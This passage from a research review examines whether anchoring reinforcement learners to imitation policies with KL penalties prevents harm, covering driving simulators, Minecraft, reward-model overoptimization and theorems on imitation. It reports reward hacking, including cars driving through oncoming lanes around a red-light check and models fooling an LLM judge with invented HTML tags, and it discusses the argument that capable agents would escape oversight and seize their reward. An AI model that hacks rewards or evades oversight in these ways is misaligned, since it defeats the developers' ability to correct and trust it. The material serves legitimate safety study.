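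Developers already leave the penalty out of many recipes that use verifiable rewards. But Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, broadly agrees that they do so because such rewards are harder to over-optimize, which is different from thinking that human behavior holds a model back. Silver is pursuing the broader idea. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup Ineffable* (2026), he has long argued that only reinforcement learning could produce AI that surpasses human knowledge. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, has invested in his new company, Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build agents that discover knowledge for themselves. The investment shows that the idea has backers, but not whether the company's agents will have an anchor.

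Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this approach increases some risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, and systems that do not think in human terms may be harder to interpret. Their main safeguard is to keep correcting the reward. For instance, a system told to make paperclips would have its reward changed when people showed concern, well before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that this safeguard does not guarantee perfect alignment.

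This works only if people can see mistakes while they can still fix them, and the agent lets them do so. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the agent would allow it. They argue that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner would probably recognize an incentive to escape oversight and take control of its own reward, if its available actions made this possible and several other assumptions held. This disagreement is at least as important as the one about anchors, because a developer who gives up the anchor has to rely on correction.

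### Five questions that divide the views

The three views can all be partly right. Staying close to a trustworthy policy might be safe, a learned copy of that policy might not be good enough, and developers might remove the anchor anyway because it makes their systems less capable. Which of these are true depends on five narrower questions.

The table lists what each view predicts. The entries for the general recipe are the most speculative, since nobody has defended that view in full. The entries for the human ceiling that mention an anchor or a penalty also go beyond what Silver and Sutton wrote.

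| Question | General recipe | Loosening anchor | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reward right? | Roughly right is enough, because the anchor limits the damage from errors. | It will be wrong somewhere, and a capable planner will exploit the error. | It will start out imperfect, but people can correct it as they see the results. |
| Is the anchor a faithful model of people? | Yes, closely enough, and more data will improve it. | Not in new situations, and more data will help only very slowly. | This matters little, because human behavior is the wrong standard. |
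| What can a penalty guarantee over long sequences of actions? | If each step is ordinary, the whole plan will usually be ordinary too. | Very little, unless designers set a tight limit on total divergence over the agent's lifetime. | It would get in the way, because good long-term plans include steps that people would not choose. |
| Does humanlike behavior imply benign aims? | For the most part, since the main danger is bizarre behavior. | It doesn't have to, as long as the people imitated would never cause the disaster in question. | No, because imitators also pick up human errors and biases. |
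| How much superhuman ability does a strong penalty give up? | Little, since anchored game agents became much stronger while staying humanlike. | Some. A safe system could be clearly superhuman but would fall short of the best possible. | A great deal, including most new discoveries. |

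## Tests in simulated driving and Minecraft

Unlike a board game, driving has no rule that settles who did well. Drivers want to reach a destination without crashing, but they also rely on customs, such as which side of the road to use and who goes first at a junction. Researchers have trained simulated drivers by self-play both with and without a human anchor, and some have produced fairly humanlike driving with no human data. We can therefore ask whether the humanlike driving comes from the anchor or the reward.

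### Thirty minutes of human driving

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) uses a simulator that recreates nine-second traffic scenes from recordings by Waymo's cars. The same policy controls every car in a scene. A car earns one point if it gets within two meters of its destination in time, and nothing otherwise. The simulator removes any car that crashes or leaves the road. The reward does not depend on speed, the distance to other cars or the rules of the road. Cornelisse and Vinitsky left these out so that good habits would have to come from the anchor, an imitation policy trained on 30 minutes of human driving.

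The anchored cars reached their destinations 93% of the time, left the road 3.5% of the time and collided 3% of the time. These figures come from the training scenes, with copies of the same policy driving the other cars, and cars without an anchor did about as well there. The difference appeared when a trained policy drove a single car among recordings of human drivers. The results for 10,000 new scenes were:

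| Policy | Reached destination | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 44% | 19% | 14% |
| Self-play without an anchor | 67% | 7% | 27% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 76% | 9% | 15% |

The anchor nearly halved the collision rate. As in Diplomacy, agents that had learned only from copies of themselves did much worse among people. The main measure of humanlikeness was the average distance between a car and where the human driver with the same destination had been at the same moment. In the training scenes, the anchor reduced this distance by about 60%, and the share of destinations reached fell by only one percentage point.

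A 15% collision rate is still terrible. Some of these crashes were unavoidable, because the recorded drivers continue along their paths even if another car is in the way.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version with the equivalent of about 63 years of simulated driving. The reward is still simple, with one point for reaching the destination and minus one for a collision or for leaving the road. They trained cars with and without the anchor under the same reward, which makes this the cleanest test of what an anchor adds.

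| Measure | No anchor | Anchor from 30 minutes of data |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions among recorded drivers | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Left the road among recorded drivers | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Share of at-fault collisions with a speed change above 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| Average time to finish a scene | 3.8 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

The realism score comes from a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic. The most striking result is that severe at-fault collisions, those above 15 mph, fell from around 50 to around one over about 10,000 scenes. The anchored cars also stayed farther behind the car ahead and yielded more often at intersections.

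However, they left the road more than twice as often. The combined rate of at-fault collisions and road departures fell only from 2.7% to 2.1%. The imitation policy completes just 37% of scenes without a crash or a road departure, and the anchored cars may have picked up some of its faults. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had already noticed that a stronger penalty made their cars leave the road more often. With an anchor trained on only ten minutes of data, the total collision rate, including crashes that were not the car's fault, was 3.9%, compared with 2.7% without an anchor.

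Much of the improvement may come from the cars driving more slowly. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so a car gets more reward by arriving sooner, and nothing in this reward directly discourages speeding. The anchor partly corrects for that, but a designer could also do so by changing the reward.

### A model of traffic as the anchor

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger anchor, a large model trained to predict how everyone in a traffic scene will move. The planner chooses among 200 short movements at each step. It is about 50 times smaller than the anchor and sees only its local surroundings.

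The cars had a realism score of 0.70 with a reward for reaching the destination, penalties for crashing or leaving the road, and no anchor. Adding the anchor and removing the destination reward raised the score to 0.74. The anchor apparently provided enough information about where cars go and how they get there to make an explicit goal unnecessary. It therefore served partly as a reward, as well as a restraint on pursuing reward.

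The anchor did not have to be very realistic. When Chang and colleagues anchored the planner to a small traffic model with a realism score of only 0.64, the planner scored 0.73. Removing the penalty had a larger effect on pedestrians and cyclists, whose realism score fell from 0.73 to 0.61.

They also explain why a high realism score does not necessarily mean safe driving. In one scene, the human driver turned into a parking lot and the planner's car continued straight. It stayed on the road but scored low for following the map. Agents also score better if they reproduce collisions that appear in the recordings only because of sensor errors. Cornelisse and colleagues saw a similar mismatch. A traffic model trained purely by imitation had the highest realism score in their comparison, 0.755, but caused more than twice as many collisions as their anchored cars.

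### Realistic driving without human data

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a driving policy without any recordings of people. The policy learned from 1.6 billion kilometers of self-play in their simulator, GIGAFLOW. It beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including two that use scenes from real roads. In GIGAFLOW, with copies of the policy driving the other cars and every car set to drive cautiously, it averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents.

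GIGAFLOW's realism score was 0.62, compared with 0.72 for recorded human driving and 0.50 for cars that never moved. This score is not directly comparable with those of Cornelisse and colleagues' cars, which were given each human driver's final position, because the GIGAFLOW cars were given only plausible destinations sampled from the map.

So an anchor is not necessary for fairly humanlike driving. But human knowledge entered GIGAFLOW through its nine-term reward. Besides reaching goals and avoiding crashes, the cars gain or lose points for staying centered in their lane, driving in its direction, stopping at red lights, and accelerating smoothly. The weights vary from car to car, so the policy also learns to cope with aggressive drivers and a few who drive against traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept simulated red lights to ten seconds or less, because a policy that discounts later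 rewards might otherwise learn to run the long ones.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues cite it as an example of laborious reward engineering, which they hope to replace with about an hour of data collection. Both descriptions seem fair, because nine terms is few for describing good driving, but several of them specify conventions that an anchor would otherwise have to supply.

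For ordinary driving, then, an anchor and a detailed reward can partly substitute for each other. With an anchor, a planner can learn customs that nobody thought to write into the reward, along with some of the bad habits in the human data. A detailed reward avoids those habits but covers only what its designers included. None of these studies added an anchor to a reward as detailed as GIGAFLOW's, so we do not know how much the anchor would help there.

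Researchers have continued to work without anchors. *SHRED* (2026) trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together, with separate rewards for each. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) also relies on the reward to define good driving.

### Minecraft

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), from OpenAI, used an anchor for a different reason. Making a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft requires a long series of steps to gather materials and turn them into tools. An agent that acts at random will almost never complete them, so it has no reward to learn from. The researchers first trained an imitation policy on online videos of people playing. The videos do not record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers paid contractors about $2,000 for recordings that did, and used these to infer the missing actions.

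They then trained the policy by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The agent learned to craft a diamond pickaxe, which no earlier agent had done. An agent that started from the same imitation policy but trained without the penalty got stuck on early items such as planks and crafting tables. Training on the first steps probably overwrote skills that would only have been useful later, while the penalty preserved those skills until the agent could use them.

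This is good evidence that an anchor helps exploration, although human data is not the only way to make progress in Minecraft. Within a year, an agent called DreamerV3 had learned to collect diamonds without human data, though it used simpler controls and did not go on to make the pickaxe.

### Which features of board games remain

Simulated driving and Minecraft are closer to the open world than chess or Go, but they share some of the features that make board games easy to study.

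| Feature of board games | Simulated driving | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator in which mistakes do no damage | Remains | Remains |
| A clear goal | Partly remains. Reaching a destination is clear, but driving well is not. | Remains for a chosen item, although the game itself sets no single goal. |
| A small set of actions | Mostly remains, with 12 actions in GIGAFLOW and 651 in Cornelisse and Vinitsky's study. | Gone. The agent uses a mouse and keyboard, as a person would. |
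| Rules that fully define success | Gone. Designers choose which customs to reward. | Partly remains. The game registers whether the agent has made an item. |
| Data from people with the same goal as the agent | Mostly remains, since drivers also want to arrive safely. | Partly remains. Players pursue many different projects. |

The lack of a full definition of success matters most for anchoring. Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that the game studies had the true reward, while their own study relied on imitation to fill in the missing parts of the reward. They say it is unclear whether a KL penalty can do that. The 2026 results suggest that it can for pace and following distance, at least in short scenes.

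Diplodocus played against people who could respond to it, while the simulated cars drove among recordings, simple driving programs or copies of themselves. In that respect, the driving tests are further from the open world than the Diplomacy tournament was. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open whether their results would carry over to real roads.

### Whether the tests involve harmful strategies

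Collisions are a kind of harm, and none of the game studies measured harm. But the reward already penalized collisions, and human drivers already tried to avoid them. The anchor reduced collisions by helping cars anticipate others and stopping them from rushing. Preventing harm with an anchor is harder when the harmful action earns the highest reward.

The nearest example comes from cars trained without an anchor to human behavior. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed much of the GIGAFLOW recipe on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their simulator penalized cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. Some cars learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane, which is a form of reward hacking, or scoring well in a way the designers did not want. Sisask and colleagues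 attributed about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected to this trick. Most of the others arose because the test environment defined a violation differently. GIGAFLOW's cars ran very few red lights with what appears to be a similar reward, so the problem may depend on small details.

An anchor might have prevented the trick, since people rarely drive into oncoming traffic to get past a red light. But the order of the KL divergence could matter. Both studies led by Cornelisse use the anchor-first order, KL(anchor‖planner). Suppose a planner copies the anchor, except that it gives 1% probability to an action people almost never take. A car that makes ten decisions a second would then take that action about once every ten seconds. The anchor-first divergence is only about 0.01 nats, however rare the action is among people. The planner-first divergence, which Chang and colleagues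 use, is about 0.08 nats if the anchor gives the action a one-in-a-million chance, and it grows as the action gets rarer among people.

None of these studies tested an anchor against a known loophole in the reward. Such a test would be fairly easy in Sisask and colleagues' setup. Researchers could keep the faulty stop line, add an anchor, and count how often the cars still used the oncoming lane at different penalty weights.

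## Known rules and scores against imperfect rewards

Cars in Sisask and colleagues' simulator drove around the stop line, which their reward did not penalize. A chess program cannot go wrong in this way, because the rules determine exactly which position each move leads to and who has won, and winning is what its designers want. A stronger search may find moves that no person would consider, but those moves are good if they win the game.

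Diplomacy is less predictable, but once all seven players have given their orders, the rules determine the next position and eventually the score.

Most systems outside games optimize a proxy reward, which nearly always differs in some cases from what the designers want. A stronger optimizer is more likely to find those cases, and the problem will not show up in its score because the score measures the proxy. The game experiments could not show whether anchoring to human behavior protects people from a badly specified goal, because the agents' goals were correct.

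### Errors in a game planner's estimates

Game planners can still be wrong about how good a position is. The planners that Jacob and colleagues built for chess, Go and Diplomacy rely on a neural network's estimates, most heavily in Diplomacy, where they look only one turn ahead. A planner that picks the highest-rated of 30 actions will tend to pick one whose value the network overestimates. Anchoring to human play should reduce this problem, because the network learned from human games and is probably most accurate about humanlike play.

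This may be part of the reason that a light anchor beat no anchor in Diplomacy. Jacob and colleagues attribute the result to humanlike opponents instead, and their experiments do not separate the two explanations. But Bakhtin and colleagues credit anchored self-play with making Diplodocus's value estimates more accurate. Their example is the stalemate line, a defensive position that holds only if the defender plays accurately. The imitation policy blunders too often to hold one, so value estimates based on its play will be too low for these positions.

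But a value error is a wrong prediction of a score that the game eventually reveals, so more play can correct it, whereas more training against a proxy reward does not correct the proxy.

### Optimizing a flawed reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model optimizes a flawed reward. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

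The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these curves fit the gold score well:

- Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. According to these formulas, best-of-n sampling loses its entire gain when the divergence reaches four times its value at the gold score's peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Beyond that point, the optimized model is worse than the one it started from. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports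 that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps to explain the peak. An anchor gives three responses probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score. Suppose that the spurious score is 1 for the third response and 0 for the others. The proxy rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response has the highest reward. The formula for the anchored policy gives:

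| Penalty weight λ | Probability of the worst response | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 2% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.004 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 3.05 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

A moderate penalty helps here because the proxy is accurate for the two common responses. As the penalty weakens, the planner first moves from the second response to the first, which is a real improvement, and then to the third. The proxy reward does not show where the improvement ends.

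Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty and found that it barely changed the gold score at any given divergence, so adding a penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

Their results also make it hard to specify a safe amount of divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to get similar gains, and they point out that a small, well-targeted change could alter behavior substantially with little KL divergence.

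A model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at almost the same divergence. This is mildly reassuring about stronger planners, but it compares only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate its reward. Gao and colleagues caution that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The damage a wrong reward can do within a small KL budget depends on how often extreme errors occur. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the chance of exceeding a value falls at least exponentially as the value rises, while in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, it falls more slowly than any exponential.

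Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the anchor, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the anchor. If the heavy tail comes from the error, these policies may be no more useful than the anchor. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

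Suppose a policy copies the anchor, except that it raises the chance of a reward above some threshold t to 10/t. Those rare responses add at least 10 points to the average, whatever t is. The table gives the divergence when the anchor's chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) or e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
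| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a light tail, rarer and more extreme responses save nothing, because they become improbable as fast as they become valuable. With a heavy tail, the same 10 points eventually cost almost no KL. The anchored objective then has no best policy at all, since the constant Z in the formula is infinite. (A real language model has finitely many possible responses, so this is strictly true only of an idealized one, but a reward with large enough extremes would behave in much the same way.)

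Diplomacy agents could not have had this problem, because the game's scores are bounded. Designers of other systems can cap their rewards too, but a cap may introduce a different error. For example, Kwa and colleagues write that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty weight would more likely increase both reward and divergence, and might also make the model more useful. They are more pessimistic about holding the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some runs. Once the KL divergence reaches the target, a model may gain more reward by making its rare hacks more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

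They then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one test, on random tokens, was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the anchor and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely with these two reward models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

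Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty leads to ever higher true utility if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of utility, but they doubt that real errors are independent. If a reward model is accurate about very good and very bad responses but noisy about mediocre ones, the highest scores will mostly go to mediocre responses that the model happens to overrate, even when the errors are normally distributed and average zero. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this kind explains the decline Gao and colleagues measured, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

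### A guarantee based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by changing both the penalty and the assumption about the reward. It starts from how designers choose proxies. In a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. But a planner that maximizes average speed parks its cars on the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the drivers behind those cars wait indefinitely.

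A proxy is called r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is a positive number r over the states and actions that the anchor visits. Such a proxy can still be completely wrong everywhere else. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing an r-correlated proxy leads to a lower true reward than the anchor gets.

For any planner that stays within the states and actions the anchor sometimes visits, they prove that

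true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

Both gains are relative to the anchor, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the anchor. The last term contains the chi-squared divergence, χ². We calculate it by dividing how often the planner visits each state-action pair by how often the anchor does, averaging this ratio over the planner's visits, and subtracting one.

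In the three-response example, r is 0.82. At λ = 0.1, the bound guarantees that true quality rises by at least 0.06, and it actually rises by 0.07. At λ = 0.02, the bound allows a fall of up to 0.30, and the actual fall is 0.27. A designer who knew r could therefore have seen, without measuring true quality, that the policy at λ = 0.1 was safe and the one at λ = 0.02 might not be.

Chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio of the two probabilities, while KL grows with the logarithm of that ratio. Taking a one-in-a-million action 1% of the time adds only about 0.08 nats of KL, but it raises the chi-squared divergence to about 100. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of penalty also helps with heavy tails. The paper uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting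 case and, at order 2, equals ln(1 + χ²). Limiting a higher-order Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards where limiting KL does not.

The other change is to compare the states visited instead of the choices made in each state. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the distribution of actions but moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can provide a general guarantee like theirs. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are the same.

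The tests covered four realistic settings. The pandemic planner sets lockdown rules, and its proxy reward leaves out the political cost. The insulin planner's proxy puts too much weight on saving money. In the chatbot test, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Setting | Anchor policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visited states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
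|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

This is the best evidence that anchoring can limit the harm from a wrong reward. Optimizing the proxy without a penalty was disastrous in all four settings, and the ordinary KL penalty prevented nearly all of the damage. In the pandemic and insulin tests, however, it did so by keeping the planner's performance at about the anchor's level.

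Comparing visited states seems to matter more than the choice of divergence. KL on visited states and actions scored −48.9 in the insulin test, almost as well as chi-squared, and KL on visited states alone had the best pandemic result of any penalty, at −10.24. The chatbot difference is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. These scores come from each method's best penalty weight, which a designer would not know without measuring the true reward.

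The theory suggests a weight, but it depends on r, and rare disasters make r very hard to estimate. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward in ordinary situations, where the true reward has a standard deviation of 1. The proxy ignores a disaster that lowers the true reward by a million and happens one time in a billion under the anchor. Including the disaster lowers the correlation to about 0.03, so the guarantee requires a much stronger penalty. A designer who estimated r from a million samples would almost certainly see no disasters and conclude that it was 0.9.

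Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, are more cautious: they treat the true reward as unknown and choose the policy that does best under the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation r. Their penalty resembles that of Laidlaw and colleagues, but it grows without limit relative to the proxy reward as r approaches zero. Their method gave better worst-case results than the earlier one across five environments. They also note that the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward could be in situations the anchor never visits, which is where Cohen and colleagues expect a learned anchor to be least reliable.

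### Improving the reward or the training

Another approach is to make the reward harder to exploit. *ODIN* (2024) addresses a common flaw in reward models, which is that they favor long answers. A larger KL weight kept answers from growing but made them less likely to win comparisons. Training the reward model to score length and quality separately, then discarding the length score, worked better.

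In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) try to address reward-model flaws that nobody has identified. They repeatedly draw several responses from a language model, pick the one the reward model scores highest, and train the reward model to score these picks lower relative to reference responses. The reward model must still predict the human preferences in the data, so the training mainly lowers scores that the data does little to support.

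With this reward, best-of-n summaries beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the ordinary reward model. Xu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The resulting model performed well despite diverging far from the original data, so distance from the anchor is not always a sign of reward hacking. Their theoretical guarantee, however, compares their method only with policies that the data covers.

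Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead change the training by penalizing large gradients. They argue that hacks often lie on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the response makes a big difference to the score. The penalty steers training toward flatter regions, where the reward tends to be more accurate. The first row below gives win rates against reference answers, and the others give accuracy on school math problems.

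| Source of reward | Model size (parameters) | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

The judge had access to the correct answers, but training still exploited it. In a similar run, a smaller model fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. In the second row, the KL penalty prevented most of the damage, a better result than Gao and colleagues found for it, and the gradient penalty did better still.

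Ackermann and colleagues also tried replacing the anchor with the current model at regular intervals. On a summarization task, this raised one model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no setting of the ordinary penalty did as well. Three of the four models they tested improved. Some of the benefit of a KL penalty may therefore come from steadier training, which does not require staying close to the original model.

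All of these models are small, and the tests measure average quality, so the results are weak evidence about rare and serious harm. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favor a wrong answer if the reward is high across a broad, flat region around it. Lambert observes that many alternatives to the KL penalty have appeared in the research literature and then disappeared by the next generation of models.

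### Verifiable rewards

An answer key is much closer to the final score of a game, and odd formatting cannot pass for a correct solution. In the last two rows of the table, the KL penalty made no difference or lowered accuracy, which supports the developers who leave it out when they train on such rewards.

Fixed rules can still misdirect training. The reward in those two rows also gave credit for using the required format, and without regularization, training improved the smaller model mainly on that easier part, which reduced its accuracy somewhat. On a harder set of math problems, a model trained without regularization kept improving on the easiest questions after the first 250 steps, while its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. Ackermann and colleagues count this as reward hacking, though it is mild.

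The larger limitation is that a check may not cover everything that matters. In chess, only the result matters, but a programming agent can pass every test by writing code that works only on the tests, or it can write good code and delete someone's files along the way. If developers remove the anchor because the check is reliable, they also lose whatever protection the anchor gave against harms the check does not measure.

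## Whether a learned anchor stays human in new situations

When the reward misses a harm, an anchor protects against it only if the anchor gives the harmful actions a low probability in the situations where the planner could take them. Developers can only anchor to a model trained on records of human behavior, and that model has to extrapolate in situations unlike any in the records.

### Game records and text

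The game studies had unusually good records of human play. Each of Maia's training games shows two people of known rating trying to win under fixed rules, and it includes the exact position before each move. The anchored agents then played the same game from the same starting position. Most games of chess or Go soon depart from any earlier game, so the agents met new positions, but these mostly combined familiar patterns.

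Language models learn from text, some of it fiction, that many kinds of people wrote for many purposes. The text often leaves out what the writer knew, what they wanted and what happened afterwards. People also use a model in situations for which the text has few or no examples, such as operating software newer than the training text or directing hundreds of copies of itself. More text would not show how people direct copies of themselves, because no one has ever done it.

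An imitator can also reach unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which can put a robot in a state that no demonstration covers. *World Action Planner* (2026) proves a worst case in which an expert's action in each state is unrelated to their actions elsewhere, so the data contain no information about unvisited states and the imitator has to guess. Human behavior is much more regular than that, so a good imitator can often work out what a person would do. The dispute is about how often it can do this and what happens when it fails.

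Games can also be restarted. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, observe that earlier mathematical guarantees for imitation all assumed that the learner could restart too. They contrast this with the case of a sales representative who emails clients. Nobody can reset a damaged relationship and try again, or simulate the clients accurately enough to practice on them.

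### Close to the imitator, far from people

A planner can stay close to an imitation policy and still be far from people, even if the imitator is an excellent predictor. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the planner copies the imitator exactly. If the imitator gives a probability of 0.1% to an action that people never take, the planner's KL divergence from people is infinite. Making the imitator more accurate leaves the divergence infinite unless the imitator rules the action out completely. With ordinary distances, two towns that are each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other, but KL divergence has no such rule.

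The planner takes the forbidden action only once in a thousand opportunities, so the infinite divergence overstates the problem in this case. The paper's main theorem is more troubling because it covers planners that pursue a forbidden course of action all the time.

### The theorem

The setting is a single long life with no restarts. Trusted people choose the first actions, and a planner chooses the rest. "Trusted" means only that these people would never cause the disaster in question.

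The imitator is an idealized predictor based on Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It gives every computer program that could be generating the people's actions a starting weight, which is 2⁻ⁿ for a program n bits long. It then updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it receives data on what people do. Nobody could run this method in full, because it involves infinitely many programs.

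The theorem measures simplicity by K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x. It also refers to unprecedented events. An event is unprecedented if a program can check for it in the agent's history and it has not occurred before. One example from Cohen and colleagues is that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House.

Suppose an unprecedented event E has just occurred, and let v be any level of expected reward below the maximum the agent could get, according to its own model of the world. Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy earns more than v while satisfying

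KL(planner‖imitator) < [ K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d ] · ln 2

The divergence is in nats and covers the rest of the agent's life. (The printed theorem divides by ln 2, but the proof supports this tighter version.) The terms are:

- K(U) is the length of a program for the goal. If the goal is to maximize total reward, the program only has to add up numbers, so it is very short.
- K(E) is the length of a program that recognizes the event.
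- K(v·ξ) is the length of a program for a single number, the target value v multiplied by ξ, the probability that the predictor gave to the entire history so far. The proof uses this number to decide when a search for a good policy has gone far enough. Since v can be anything below the maximum, a slightly lower target may make the number easier to describe.
- d is a small constant for the remaining code, which Cohen and colleagues describe as a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements.

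If the terms in brackets came to 100 bits, the limit would be 69 nats. That is a lot for one sentence, but over a million actions it averages 0.00007 nats per action.

The formula doesn't depend on what people would do after the event, so the bound would be the same even if they were certain to refuse the planner's course of action. A developer who wants to rule out near-maximal reward therefore has to set the lifetime KL budget below the smallest KL divergence that a policy needs to achieve it, and a simple new event can make that divergence small.

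### Programs that change their behavior

The proof gives every program in the predictor's collection a twin that makes the same predictions until E occurs, and from then on predicts that the person will act like a reward maximizer. Writing the twin takes a limited number of extra bits, given by the sum in brackets above. If that sum is 10 bits, the twin's starting weight is at least 2⁻¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of the original's.

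Before E occurs, no data can distinguish a program from its twin, because both make the same predictions. So when E occurs, the twins still have at least about a thousandth of the total weight. The imitator's data contain no evidence that people won't turn into reward maximizers when E occurs.

A planner that starts maximizing reward at E is doing what the twins predict. Each of its actions is evidence for them, so the imitator soon comes to expect the behavior. Suppose that the twins have 0.1% of the weight, and that the ordinary programs give each step of the planner's scheme a 10% chance. The total divergence is then:

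| Steps taken | Ordinary programs only (nats) | With the twins (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 230 | 6.9 |

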